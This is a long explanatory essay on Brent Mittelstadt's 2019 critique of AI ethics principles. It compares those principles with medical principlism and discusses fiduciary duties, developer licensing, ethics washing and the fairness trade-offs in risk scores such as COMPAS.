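# "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI": Brent Mittelstadt's critique of AI ethics principles

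## The argument and the principles it was aimed at

Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, is about AI ethics principles. These are short public statements of the values that should guide AI, such as fairness, privacy or human autonomy. Companies, governments and professional bodies had issued dozens of them in the preceding three years, and they resembled the principles that doctors learn in medical school. Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that the AI principles would achieve less than medicine's had, because AI development lacks much of what made medicine's principles effective.

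### The wave of principles

Three researchers in Zurich, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, published the fullest count of AI ethics guidelines at the time in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019). Scholarly databases do not index these documents, so the researchers designed their own search. They went through four web pages that collect links to AI guidelines, searched Google for six phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and followed up the references in the documents they found. They added new documents until 23 April 2019. They included a document only if it came from an institution, referred to AI in its title or description, took a moral position on what people ought to do, and was available in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

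Eighty-four documents met the inclusion criteria, and 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Twenty-one came from the United States and 13 from the United Kingdom, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. The choice of languages probably explains part of that gap, since it excluded documents available only in Spanish, Portuguese or Chinese.

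Two of the researchers then coded the texts by hand and sorted the ethical content into eleven principles. None appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. The issuers used the same words but differed widely over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into effect. On transparency, for example, data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

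### The resemblance to medical ethics

The comparison with medicine came from a smaller study, *AI4People* (2018), in which Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues reported the work of a European initiative of the same name. They counted 47 principles in six prominent documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles and the tenets of the Partnership on AI (a body of companies, academics and civil society groups). They compared these with the four principles of bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They wrote that the four fitted AI "surprisingly well", but they added a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

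Three weeks later, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence adopted all five principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The group credited AI4People and the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who had first proposed the four medical principles. Its final guidelines of 2019 dropped beneficence and kept four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

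How good is the fit? The table sets the larger survey's counts beside the headings under which Floridi and colleagues discuss each value.

| Principle | Documents, of 84 (Jobin and colleagues) | Heading in Floridi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explicability |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Justice |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Non-maleficence |
| Responsibility | 60 | Explicability (as accountability) |
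| Privacy | 47 | Non-maleficence |
| Beneficence | 41 | Beneficence |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Autonomy |
| Trust | 28 | None |
| Sustainability | 14 | Beneficence |
| Dignity | 13 | Beneficence |
| Solidarity | 6 | Justice |

The most common principle in the larger survey is the one that does not come from medicine, and beneficence and autonomy each appear in fewer than half the documents. The idea that AI ethics had converged on medicine's principles therefore rests on six documents, interpreted using categories taken from medicine. The terms also change meaning when applied to AI. Autonomy in a hospital is a patient's right to decide about treatment, but Floridi and colleagues use it for AI to mean a balance between the decisions people keep and those they hand to machines. They also say that people can be in the position of either patients or doctors in relation to AI, depending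 on the circumstances and on who they are.

The resemblance between the AI principles and the medical ones gave Mittelstadt a reason to use medicine as his yardstick. But his argument is about how principles are put into practice, so it would work just as well for a list that looked nothing like the medical one.

### Principlism in medicine

Principlism is an approach to medical ethics based on Beauchamp and Childress's four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. It took shape in the United States in the late 1970s, after the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses of research subjects showed that the older Hippocratic tradition offered little protection against them. Mittelstadt credits principlism with giving doctors, policymakers and research ethics committees a common language for moral problems, and with gaining a lasting place in medical training.

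Beauchamp and Childress never meant the four principles to work as a rulebook. Each principle is binding other things being equal, but two can conflict, and there is no fixed ranking to settle which prevails. The principles are also very general. A surgeon cannot work out what to do in a particular case from "respect autonomy" alone. The approach therefore requires two further steps. Specification turns a general principle into a norm definite enough to follow in a particular setting. Balancing decides which consideration weighs more when a conflict remains.

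Suppose an adult Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion that would probably save her life. Beneficence favours the transfusion, while autonomy counts against it. Medicine has largely dealt with this case by specification. Respecting autonomy here means honouring a competent adult's informed refusal, so the surgeon does not transfuse. Now suppose the patient is six years old and her parents refuse. The norm about competent adults no longer applies. Doctors, and often a court, have to weigh the family's convictions against the child's life, and they usually give the life more weight. In both cases the four principles identify what is at stake, but a profession with agreed norms, a hospital with procedures or a judge has to settle the matter.

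### From preprint to journal

Mittelstadt posted a first version as a preprint in June 2019, under the title *AI Ethics – Too Principled to Fail?* In it, he counted at least 63 AI ethics initiatives. The journal version appeared online on 4 November 2019, with his thesis as its new title, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. There he gave the number of initiatives as 84, a figure he took from Jobin and colleagues.

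About a week after that he gave a short talk on the paper, which the University of Oxford released as a podcast. He said the article was already out of date because there were now over 100 initiatives. (An inventory by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch later passed 160, according to *Ethics guidelines will save us* on the website AI Myths.) His main worry was that so many lists created a market in which developers could pick whichever principles suited them. Each company would then specify its principles in its own way, and the resulting requirements might contradict one another. He also regretted that the Commission's expert group had dropped its planned "red lines", a list of kinds of AI that nobody should develop in Europe.

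### The argument step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument of the paper runs like this:

1. In medicine, principles came to influence practice with the help of four features of the profession.
2. AI development lacks all four, or has them only in a weak form.
3. Nothing else in AI development does the same work.
4. So we should expect principles to achieve less in AI development than they have in medicine.

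The first of the four features is a common aim backed by fiduciary duties. Doctors work for the patient's health and must act in the patient's interest, whereas a company's developers answer first to its shareholders. The second is professional history and norms. Medicine has worked out over centuries what a good doctor does, and nobody has a comparable account of a good AI developer. The third is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and a stock of precedents. The equivalent methods in AI have mostly been tested in universities. The fourth is legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim and lose the licence to practise, but most AI developers are not licensed.

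Mittelstadt argues for the third premise in passing, without stating it outright. He allows that fear of bad publicity might keep companies honest, but only while public attention lasts. Individual conscience might also do so, and he mentions the protests by Google employees as some cause for hope, but people who put the public before their employer tend to suffer for it personally. Data protection law covers only some of the risks.

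The first premise needs the most care because it is a causal claim based on one profession. Mittelstadt writes that principlism has influenced medical ethics "owing to the four characteristics analysed above", but medicine has all four at once. We cannot tell from this one case whether all four were necessary, whether one mattered most, or whether something else explains the influence. The paper describes other differences that could explain it. Medicine has narrower aims than AI, which can be used in any line of work, and the effects of a doctor's decision are often quick and visible, whereas a designer may never see the effects of a design decision. Separating these explanations would require examining occupations that have only some of the four characteristics, which the paper does not do.

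It is also not quite clear what medicine's success consists of. Mittelstadt concedes that principlism "has not been an unqualified success" and that doctors seldom appeal to the high-level principles when they make clinical decisions, relying mostly on hospital policies and precedents. He offers no measure of how much the principles have improved medical practice. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect less of AI principles, but it does not establish how much less.

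### Modest and stronger readings

The paper argues for more than its title, which claims only that principles are not sufficient. Hardly anyone in the debate disputed that. The High-Level Expert Group had written in its draft that "mere good intentions are not enough". Floridi and colleagues attached 20 recommendations to their five principles, including an EU oversight agency similar to the European Medicines Agency and a process for compensating people harmed by AI. In January 2019, Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup and colleagues, also with bioethics in mind, had called agreement on principles "only a starting point" in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*.

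But Mittelstadt also makes three stronger claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that principles will have little effect on AI development. This claim relies on the comparison with medicine, so the causal doubts above apply to it directly. The second is that agreement on principles hides disagreement, because words like "fairness" mean different things to people with different politics. This claim depends little on the comparison and would hold even if AI developers had licences and a Hippocratic oath. The third, a political claim, is that declarations by companies give policymakers a reason not to pursue new regulation. The expert group had said that its guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation, but governments and lobbyists may still use them that way. Testing whether principles delay laws would require evidence about what legislators do afterwards,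 which the comparison with medicine does not provide.

Mittelstadt accepts that principles can focus public debate on a common set of issues and make developers and institutions aware of them, and he calls high-level consensus "encouraging". In the press release that accompanied the paper, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), he welcomed the trend but objected to "a simple copy and paste" from medicine. He proposes supplementing principles with binding accountability structures, case studies of AI systems inside companies, licences for developers of high-risk systems, and an ethics that judges businesses as well as individual engineers.

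### Ethics washing

Later authors often cite the paper in discussions of ethics washing because of its political claim. Ethics washing means using ethical statements to look responsible or to delay regulation without changing conduct. The term was already in use. Jobin and colleagues cite a 2018 chapter by Ben Wagner, "Ethics as an escape from regulation. From 'ethics-washing' to ethics-shopping?", and the "ethics-shopping" in its title resembles the market that Mittelstadt described in his talk.

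In the paper, Mittelstadt reports that critics have described many initiatives, especially those with industry sponsors, as "mere virtue-signalling intended to delay regulation", a view he finds "difficult to dismiss". He later warns that principles without sanctions risk giving "false assurances" of ethical or trustworthy AI. Virtue-signalling implies insincerity, but even sincere people can give false assurances if nothing makes them keep to their principles when doing so becomes expensive. In the press release, Mittelstadt called AI developers "often well-meaning". His four-feature argument relies only on the risk of false assurances, so it would be the same if all developers were well-meaning.

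## Common aims, fiduciary duties and professional norms

Mittelstadt's first claim is that medicine's principles are much easier to use because doctors and patients share a broad aim, the patient's health, even when they disagree about what health is or which treatment is worthwhile. When autonomy and beneficence conflict, everyone involved is at least supposed to start from the patient's interests. The doctor has a fiduciary duty to do so because the patient depends on the doctor's judgment.

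AI development has no equivalent of the patient in medicine. Private companies build most AI systems and sell them to courts, insurers and other customers, whose interests may conflict with those of the defendant or policyholder the system assesses. Developers work under managers who want lower costs and higher profits. Mittelstadt concludes that ethical decision-making becomes competitive rather than cooperative. People who disagree about what fairness requires are then bargaining on behalf of different parties, with no shared client whose interests could help them agree.

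Medicine also faces commercial pressure, since hospitals have budgets and drug companies have shareholders. Mittelstadt anticipates this objection but calls the similarity to AI development superficial. He argues that doctors face less of this pressure than developers do, and that strict regulations stop medical institutions from putting profit before patients' well-being. He does not say how large the difference is.

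The spread of private equity in American medicine offers a rough test of the profession's safeguards, because a new owner may push harder for profit while doctors' licences and duties stay the same. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* reports that private equity firms owned at least 386 US hospitals by November 2023, about 30% of the for-profit ones, and describes the evidence on quality of care as mixed. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites a 25.4% rise in adverse events such as falls and infections among Medicare patients at hospitals bought by these firms, compared with other hospitals. But Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after firms bought primary care practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits.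 Commercial pressure can apparently harm patients despite medicine's safeguards, though it does not always do so.

Mittelstadt's reply also changes his argument a little. If hospitals behave well because they are regulated, then the common aim matters less in itself, and his first claim starts to depend on his fourth, about legal accountability. A chemist at a drug company has no patients and owes no fiduciary duty to the people who take the drug, who rely largely on a regulator's power to refuse to approve it. She arguably resembles an AI developer more than a doctor does. Mittelstadt seems to accept the implication, since he writes that if AI ethics produced a regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties to users, the principled approach could count as a success.

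### The marks of a profession

Mittelstadt lists five features of a formal profession. The table compares AI development with each, mostly using what he says about software engineering, which he considers the field most similar to AI development.

| Mark | What it involves | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised education and training | Extensive study, typically for an accredited degree | Partly present: accredited software engineering degrees exist, but developers come from many disciplines |
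| Commitment to public service | A public declaration to serve society ahead of private gain | Absent in companies, perhaps implicit in public bodies |
| Higher standard of care | Stricter ethical standards than in ordinary business | No settled standard |
| Enforcement and self-governance | A code of ethics, with a disciplinary system run by the profession | Codes exist, but associations can do little more than expel a member |
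| Licensing | Only people with a state-backed licence may practise | Not generally required, with some national exceptions for software engineers |

The five marks of a profession are less independent than they look in a list. Expulsion from a professional association frightens a doctor because it can come with the loss of a livelihood, but it means little to an engineer who needs no licence to work. AI development falls short on the five marks largely because it lacks one of them, licensing, which would support several of the others.

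Mittelstadt's second claim is that AI development has had no moments comparable to those in which people recognised medicine's obligations and turned them into specific duties. The first code of the American Medical Association, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of the doctor's duty to do good. Respect for autonomy came later, and some of the largest changes followed scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 responded to the experiments of Nazi doctors. The US National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

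Much of what Mittelstadt presents as a profession learning from its failures came from outsiders. American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in their verdict, and Congress passed the National Research Act. The Hippocratic tradition was over two thousand years old when it failed to prevent the Tuskegee study. So a long history probably matters less than Mittelstadt suggests, and outside intervention matters more.

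The two largest professional associations for software, the ACM and the IEEE, do have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt finds them short and theoretical next to the American Medical Association's, with few specific norms of behaviour. He also gives reasons to doubt that time alone will fix this. Large teams spread over several countries build a single system, and perhaps no member understands all of it. When it does harm, people can rarely trace the fault to one person's decision. It is hard to write down what a good developer would have done in such a case.

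### Whether the principles guide clinicians

The comparison also assumes that the four principles influence what doctors do. There is little direct evidence on this, and the best-known quantitative test did not involve doctors. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, gave 94 first-year psychology students in Australia four medical scenarios, including one about a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses. The students rated how ethical the action in each scenario was and whether they would do the same. They then compared six principles (the four, plus confidentiality and truth-telling) in all 15 pairs, and Page calculated a weight for each principle from their answers.

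Non-maleficence had the highest average weight, 0.25, compared with 0.12 to 0.16 for the other principles. But the weights did not predict the students' judgements. None of the 24 correlations between a principle's weight and a scenario's rating was significant, and the largest was −0.17. Page concludes that people say they value the principles but do not use them directly when they decide.

Page's result is weaker evidence about medicine than it seems. Besides the choice of participants, the measurements were noisy. The students' comparisons had an average inconsistency score of 0.32, while the method's inventor recommends no more than 0.10. The test itself is also a problem because the four principles have no fixed ranking, so someone who reasoned exactly as Beauchamp and Childress recommend would have no general weights for Page to find. Page suggests something similar, that the details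 of a situation may "re-weight" the principles.

Studies of practising doctors are more favourable to the principles, but they are small and rely on what doctors say. *Presentation of ethical criteria during medical decision-making for critically ill patients* (Jöbges, Kumpf and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent to 195 doctors at a Berlin hospital, with 24 usable replies. It described a hypothetical patient whose condition worsened during an expensive treatment. The doctors first answered in their own words, without a list of criteria, and gave the patient's will as the leading consideration at almost every stage. When they later rated a list of criteria from 0 to 5, patient autonomy scored 4.83 and economic guidelines came last with 2.65. This fits Mittelstadt's picture of a profession that puts the patient first, although doctors who volunteer for an ethics survey are unlikely to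 say that cost matters more to them.

For *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, Ebbesen and Pedersen (2007) interviewed four Danish cancer doctors, four university biologists and four biologists at a drug company. They found all four principles reflected in the daily work of both professions. The company biologists, like the doctors, wanted to help sick people, while the university biologists mainly wanted to answer basic research questions. The company also made more time for ethical evaluation than the university, because it expected investors and consumers to punish bad behaviour.

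This is awkward for Mittelstadt's argument, because the company biologists shared the doctors' aim even though they treat no patients and work for a business. But the evidence comes from only four people in a heavily regulated industry. The researchers also designed their interviews partly to help people bring their judgements into line with general principles, so principles may be easier to find in the interviews than in daily work.

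Clinicians may also follow principles without naming them. The review *How do primary care clinicians approach hospital admission decisions* describes one study in which beneficence and non-maleficence dominated decisions even where participants did not use those words. *Dealing with ethical challenges*, a focus group study of mental health staff, found that most used no specific method for ethical problems, though one described weighing principles against each other. None of these studies compares doctors who learned the principles with doctors who did not, which would come closest to showing the influence that Mittelstadt takes for granted.

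### Principles without a profession

Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, agrees with Mittelstadt that AI development and medicine are not much alike, but denies that AI principles depend on the likeness. Beauchamp and Childress derive their four principles from what they call common morality, a set of norms that apply to everyone everywhere. Those norms therefore apply to people who build AI systems, whether or not they belong to a profession. Ratti adds that critics often expect principles to function as rules, but a community first has to distil them into standards, much as a country makes laws under a constitution.

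This addresses whether norms are justified, whereas Mittelstadt is mainly concerned with whether they have any effect. A norm can bind developers without changing what they do. Ratti's account also needs a community that can do the distilling, which is roughly what Mittelstadt says AI development lacks.

In 2022, the philosopher Elizabeth Seger argued that Mittelstadt treats principles mainly as a starting point for more specific rules. She grants that they are hard to use in this way, but says they also shape the culture of an occupation. Under the same informed consent rule, a doctor who has absorbed respect for autonomy will check that a patient understands the options, while a doctor who still thinks "doctor knows best" will get the signature and move on. Seger thinks that principles such as fairness and transparency could likewise challenge a Silicon Valley culture that prizes efficiency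 and scale, and that developers who believe in a rule's purpose are less likely to resent it or cut corners.

Seger's argument is compatible with most of Mittelstadt's thesis. She agrees that principles alone should not govern AI and that regulation is necessary to prevent ethics washing, and she proposes using both together. Her argument does count against his stronger claim that principles will have little effect, because a vague principle could change attitudes long before anyone turns it into a requirement. However, her main example comes from medicine, where American courts were already requiring informed consent before Beauchamp and Childress published their book in 1979, so it is difficult to say how much of the change came from the principle and how much from the risk of a lawsuit. Seger also relies on people's fear of rejection by their professional community, but AI developers may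 not have a single community.

### Fiduciary duties for technology companies

The law might give developers the fiduciary duties that their occupation does not. The best-known proposal comes from the American legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Mittelstadt cites. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2015) begins by explaining why doctors and lawyers owe special duties over what their clients tell them. Clients depend on the professional's skill and cannot easily monitor the work, and the professional encourages their trust. Many online companies are in a similar position. They keep their operations secret and invite trust, and their users cannot tell what will happen to their data. Balkin therefore argues that these companies should count as "information fiduciaries", with duties that may be narrower than a doctor's. He later extended the idea to the operators of robots,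 algorithms and AI agents.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, replied that the idea could make people complacent about the power of online platforms. Their summary for an online debate, *Symposium*, uses Facebook as the test case. Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Facebook's only paying customers are advertisers. A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook does not need to track people across the internet to let them talk to their friends. Surveys found that over two-thirds of its users did not know it collected data to classify their interests, so they could hardly have agreed to the terms of the relationship. Khan and Pozen see Facebook's business model, combined with its market dominance, as the main source of harm, and argue that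 a duty of loyalty would leave both in place.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (August 2026), the Munich philosopher Benjamin Lange makes a narrower case, about AI assistants that people use over weeks or months rather than platforms in general. The developer of such an assistant keeps discretion over how it behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users are vulnerable because they cannot inspect its training or check whose interests it serves. They also come to rely on it as they confide in it and adapt it to themselves.

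Lange admits that this is not enough, since employers also have discretion over things that matter a great deal to their employees, and they are not fiduciaries. There must also be an undertaking to act in the other person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. Trustees become fiduciaries by taking up a recognised legal role, but other relationships become fiduciary because of how they develop, and the undertaking can be implied. Lange finds one in the design of the product. A company that makes its assistant seem attentive, constant and concerned for the user has invited reliance, even if the company states otherwise in its terms of service. On this test, a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and a store of personal details, already qualifies.

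The developer then owes its users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty has the most far-reaching consequences. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because she had a conflict of interest when she decided. Lange argues that a company has the same kind of conflict if it tunes an assistant to keep users coming back, whether or not anyone is harmed. The company must remove the conflict if it can, or else insulate its decisions from it, for example by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that shape the assistant's behaviour. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

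The implied undertaking is probably the weakest step in Lange's argument. Many products have a friendly manner, and a customer who took that as a promise to put her interests first would usually be wrong. The argument is stronger for a companion or an adviser than for a tool for tidying spreadsheets. Some of what Khan and Pozen said about Facebook also doesn't apply to an assistant, since it gives individual advice and many of its users pay for it. The conflict with shareholders remains, and Lange concedes that current methods struggle to separate engagement from the target companies optimise their assistants for.

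This contradicts Mittelstadt's claim that AI has no fiduciary relationship less than it first appears. A moral or legal argument that developers owe a duty does not mean a court will enforce it, and Mittelstadt's comparison depends on enforceable duties. Patients can rely on a doctor's duty partly because sanctions back it. Lange addresses how companies should organise themselves and offers individual users no legal remedy. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, a contribution to the debate over Khan and Pozen's essay, pointed out that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary, in Balkin's sense, under the common law, and instead valued the idea as a model for legislation. By 2020 the idea had reached proposed federal and state privacy laws, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020).

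Lange's duties are also owed only to users. A defendant scored by a court's sentencing tool has never confided in the tool or relied on its maker, and the maker has made no commitment to him. The same is true of someone an insurer turns down because of its model. Mittelstadt mentions these settings when he says that the aims of developers, users and affected people may diverge. A fiduciary duty to users could even make matters worse for the defendant, because the user is the court.

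### Licences and red lines

Mittelstadt wants to license the developers of high-risk AI. He finds it odd that states license people who provide a public service but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. Because AI developers are so varied, he would begin with those whose systems carry elevated risk or serve the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. He cites a 1978 call for state licensing of computer professionals and admits that such proposals have had limited uptake.

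He also wants AI ethics to move from professional ethics to organisational ethics. Many sets of principles read like codes for individual engineers, and he thinks this conveniently directs attention to unethical people and away from unethical business models. This seems to conflict with his recommendation of licensing, which makes individuals answerable, since Mittelstadt says that the institutions employing developers will always constrain them. If a company can overrule its licensed engineer, or move the work to a country without licences, the licence mostly serves to identify whom to blame.

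They fit together better if the law forbids releasing a high-risk system without a licensed person's approval. An engineer who refuses her manager's orders can then point out that agreeing could end her career and that the company cannot ask an unlicensed colleague instead. But licensing determines only who may build a system. It does not address the prior question, raised by police facial recognition, of whether anyone should build it, since a competent and honest developer can build something that ought not to exist.

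That is why Mittelstadt cared about the red lines that the EU's expert group abandoned. In the talk released by the University of Oxford, he said they would have been a strong signal that AI ethics is also business ethics. A prohibition applies to a company's product, however conscientious its staff are. He said individual and organisational ethics were both important, and his only complaint was that individual ethics was getting too much of the attention.

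European law has since moved towards regulating organisations. The EU's AI Act, as Ratti notes, bans AI systems whose purposes carry unacceptable risks, including some that use face recognition. It places its duties on those who supply or use AI systems, usually companies and public bodies, and does not require individual developers to hold a licence. Seven years after Mittelstadt's paper, no country appears to license AI developers as it does doctors.

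## Turning agreed principles into decisions: contested concepts and tensions

Mittelstadt's third claim is that AI development has no proven equivalent of the ethics committees, professional boards and precedents that medicine uses to put its principles into practice. A developer who wants to build a fair system often has little guidance on what fairness requires.

### Contested concepts and specification

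Fairness is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie, writing in the 1950s, called an essentially contested concept. Reasonable people dispute what it means because they hold different moral and political views. An explanation can clear up an ordinary ambiguity, such as whether "bank" means a river's edge or a business, but it may not settle a dispute about fairness. If one person thinks a fair university admits the applicants with the best marks, and another thinks it should allow for the schools they went to, they can understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Mittelstadt sees some benefit in such vague words, since people can adapt them to the setting.

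Specification, the step from a general principle to a norm that someone can follow, exposes such disagreements. Suppose a company starts from the principle that its AI should be fair. It might derive the norm that a risk score should not treat one racial group worse than another, and then the requirement that the score's error rates differ between groups by no more than two percentage points. Almost everyone accepts the principle, but many would reject the requirement because they care about a different measure or think two points is too strict or too lax. The company cannot get from one step to the next by logic alone, so it has to make a moral decision each time, in light of the technology, the setting and local norms.

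Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on a principle does not justify the norms people derive from it. Each stage, he writes, "must be independently justified". The company cannot defend its two-point rule by pointing out how many guidelines mention fairness. This seems right, although "independently" is a little strong, because a principle of fairness does rule out some requirements, such as flagging everyone in one group. Mittelstadt also describes the aim as coherence between principles, norms and the facts of the case, so a principle can partly support a norm. But we cannot use a principle to choose between two norms that both fit it.

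### A risk score and two groups

Some American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Suppose a court applies such a score to two groups of 100 people and treats everyone above a threshold as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People the score flags | 50 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
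| Share of reoffenders the score catches | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The company that sells the score can call it fair because a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the score catches the same share of reoffenders in each. A man in group A who was never going to reoffend can call it unfair because he was four times as likely to be flagged as a similar man in group B. Both are using a sensible measure of fairness, and the instruction "be fair" doesn't specify which one to use.

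The company could try to satisfy both. It could lower the threshold for group B until the score wrongly flagged 20% of non-reoffenders in that group, which is 16 people. Even if the score then caught all 20 reoffenders, only 56% of flags in group B would be right. Or the company could raise the threshold for group A until the score wrongly flagged only 5% of non-reoffenders. If 80% of the flags were still right, the score would catch just 10 of the group's 50 reoffenders.

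No cleverer adjustment would avoid the problem, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flags that are right, and *c* the share of reoffenders the score catches. The share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags is then:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups, only *p* can differ, so groups that reoffend at different rates must have different rates of false alarms. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem for scores that give each person a probability, where the only exceptions are perfect prediction and groups with equal rates. The theorem applies to human judges as much as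 to algorithms. The three researchers deliberately did not recommend one measure over another.

The conflict has caused a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. They could both be right about the numbers because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed.

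She also points out that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and that the seriousness of each kind of error depends on how a court uses the score. If a flag leads to a longer sentence, wrongly flagging someone does more harm. If it leads to a place on a programme that helps people stay out of prison, failing to flag someone may be worse. A developer therefore cannot tell from the numbers alone which error matters more.

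### Values in the design process

Several methods, including participatory design and value-sensitive design, try to bring values into the design of technology. They generally ask a development team to find out whom a system will affect and to take those people's values into account. Mittelstadt doubts that these methods are enough. They can bring the right people and questions into the process, but they cannot build a chosen value into the product and struggle to measure how far the finished product reflects it. In the example above, even if defendants and victims of crime both helped to design the score, someone would still have to choose between the measures.

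Mittelstadt adds that researchers have mostly tried these methods in universities, which are more receptive to ethical questions than companies are. Consulting the public, employing an ethicist and settling arguments about what fairness requires all cost money. Companies often develop AI out of public view, and they may drop ethical considerations that conflict with profit.

Interviews with developers support this, though on a small scale. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) cites a study by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies developing AI. Everyone interviewed agreed that ethics was important, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises more recent surveys, which found that most developers understood at least some of the ethical implications of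 their work but felt pressure to put performance and innovation first.

Carroll and colleagues hope that customers will give companies the motive they lack. They ran a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to estimate how much users value each of the eleven principles in Jobin and colleagues' survey. The experiment covered medical, financial and educational uses of AI. Overall, privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency ranked highest, while sustainability and solidarity ranked low, though preferences varied with the country and the use. But the largest group of participants, 47%, showed no strong preference for any principle except responsibility. The researchers call this group "ethically disengaged" and see the result as a reason for regulation. It also suggests that many companies could neglect most of the principles without losing customers.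 Knowing that customers want a fair product also leaves open which kind of fairness they want.

### Three limits and four tensions

Ten months before Mittelstadt's paper appeared, Whittlestone, Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen Cave, all at Cambridge, had presented a similar diagnosis at a conference in Honolulu. Whittlestone and colleagues accept that principles are useful as a checklist and as a basis for standards and regulation, but they identify three limits:

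1. Different groups interpret principles differently. People disagree about what fairness is, and more individualist cultures may give privacy more weight than collectivist ones.
2. Principles are very general. Almost anyone can endorse AI "for the benefit of humanity", because the phrase commits them to hardly anything.
3. Principles conflict in practice, and a list does not explain what to do when they do.

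Their example of the third limit comes from the UK House of Lords, whose AI committee declared in 2018 that it is unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Some algorithms can diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors, but people may not be able to fully explain their results. If such a system is reliable and could save lives, its users might all agree that it is worth having, but the Lords' rule would forbid it.

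This example also shows that making a principle more precise is not always enough. The Lords' rule is much more definite than "AI should be transparent", but it goes wrong because it settles the conflict between explanation and benefit in advance for every case, with no mention of the conflict.

Whittlestone and colleagues therefore want AI ethics to concentrate on tensions, by which they mean conflicts between values or goals in which one seems to have to give way. They pick out four:

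1. **Better services against privacy and autonomy.** Hospitals and schools could improve with more personal data, but collecting it puts privacy and meaningful consent at risk.
2. **Accurate predictions against fair treatment.** An algorithm may be more accurate overall and still discriminate against a group that is poorly represented in its data.
3. **Personalisation against solidarity and citizenship.** Tailored messages and services are convenient, but treating each person differently may weaken what citizens have in common.
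4. **Convenience against self-actualisation and dignity.** Automation frees people from dull tasks, but it may also erode skills and practices that matter to them.

Some tensions are strict trade-offs, in which more of one value always means less of the other. Society then has to decide which value comes first. Whittlestone and colleagues regard this as a political process that needs extensive public engagement, and they warn that a cost-benefit calculation can hide value judgements. Other tensions exist only because of current technology or institutions. The conflict between accuracy and explanation, for example, has already prompted research into models that are easier to interpret. Here society can wait for a better solution, or use the technology now and accept the sacrifice until one is found.

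The distinction is useful but can be difficult to apply. The conflict in the risk score looks strict, since no engineering can remove it while the two groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect. But courts usually measure reoffending by new arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing, which a government could change. Companies also have an interest in how people classify a tension, since a company can present a conflict as strict to excuse a sacrifice of privacy, or as temporary to delay acting on it.

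### Where the two papers differ

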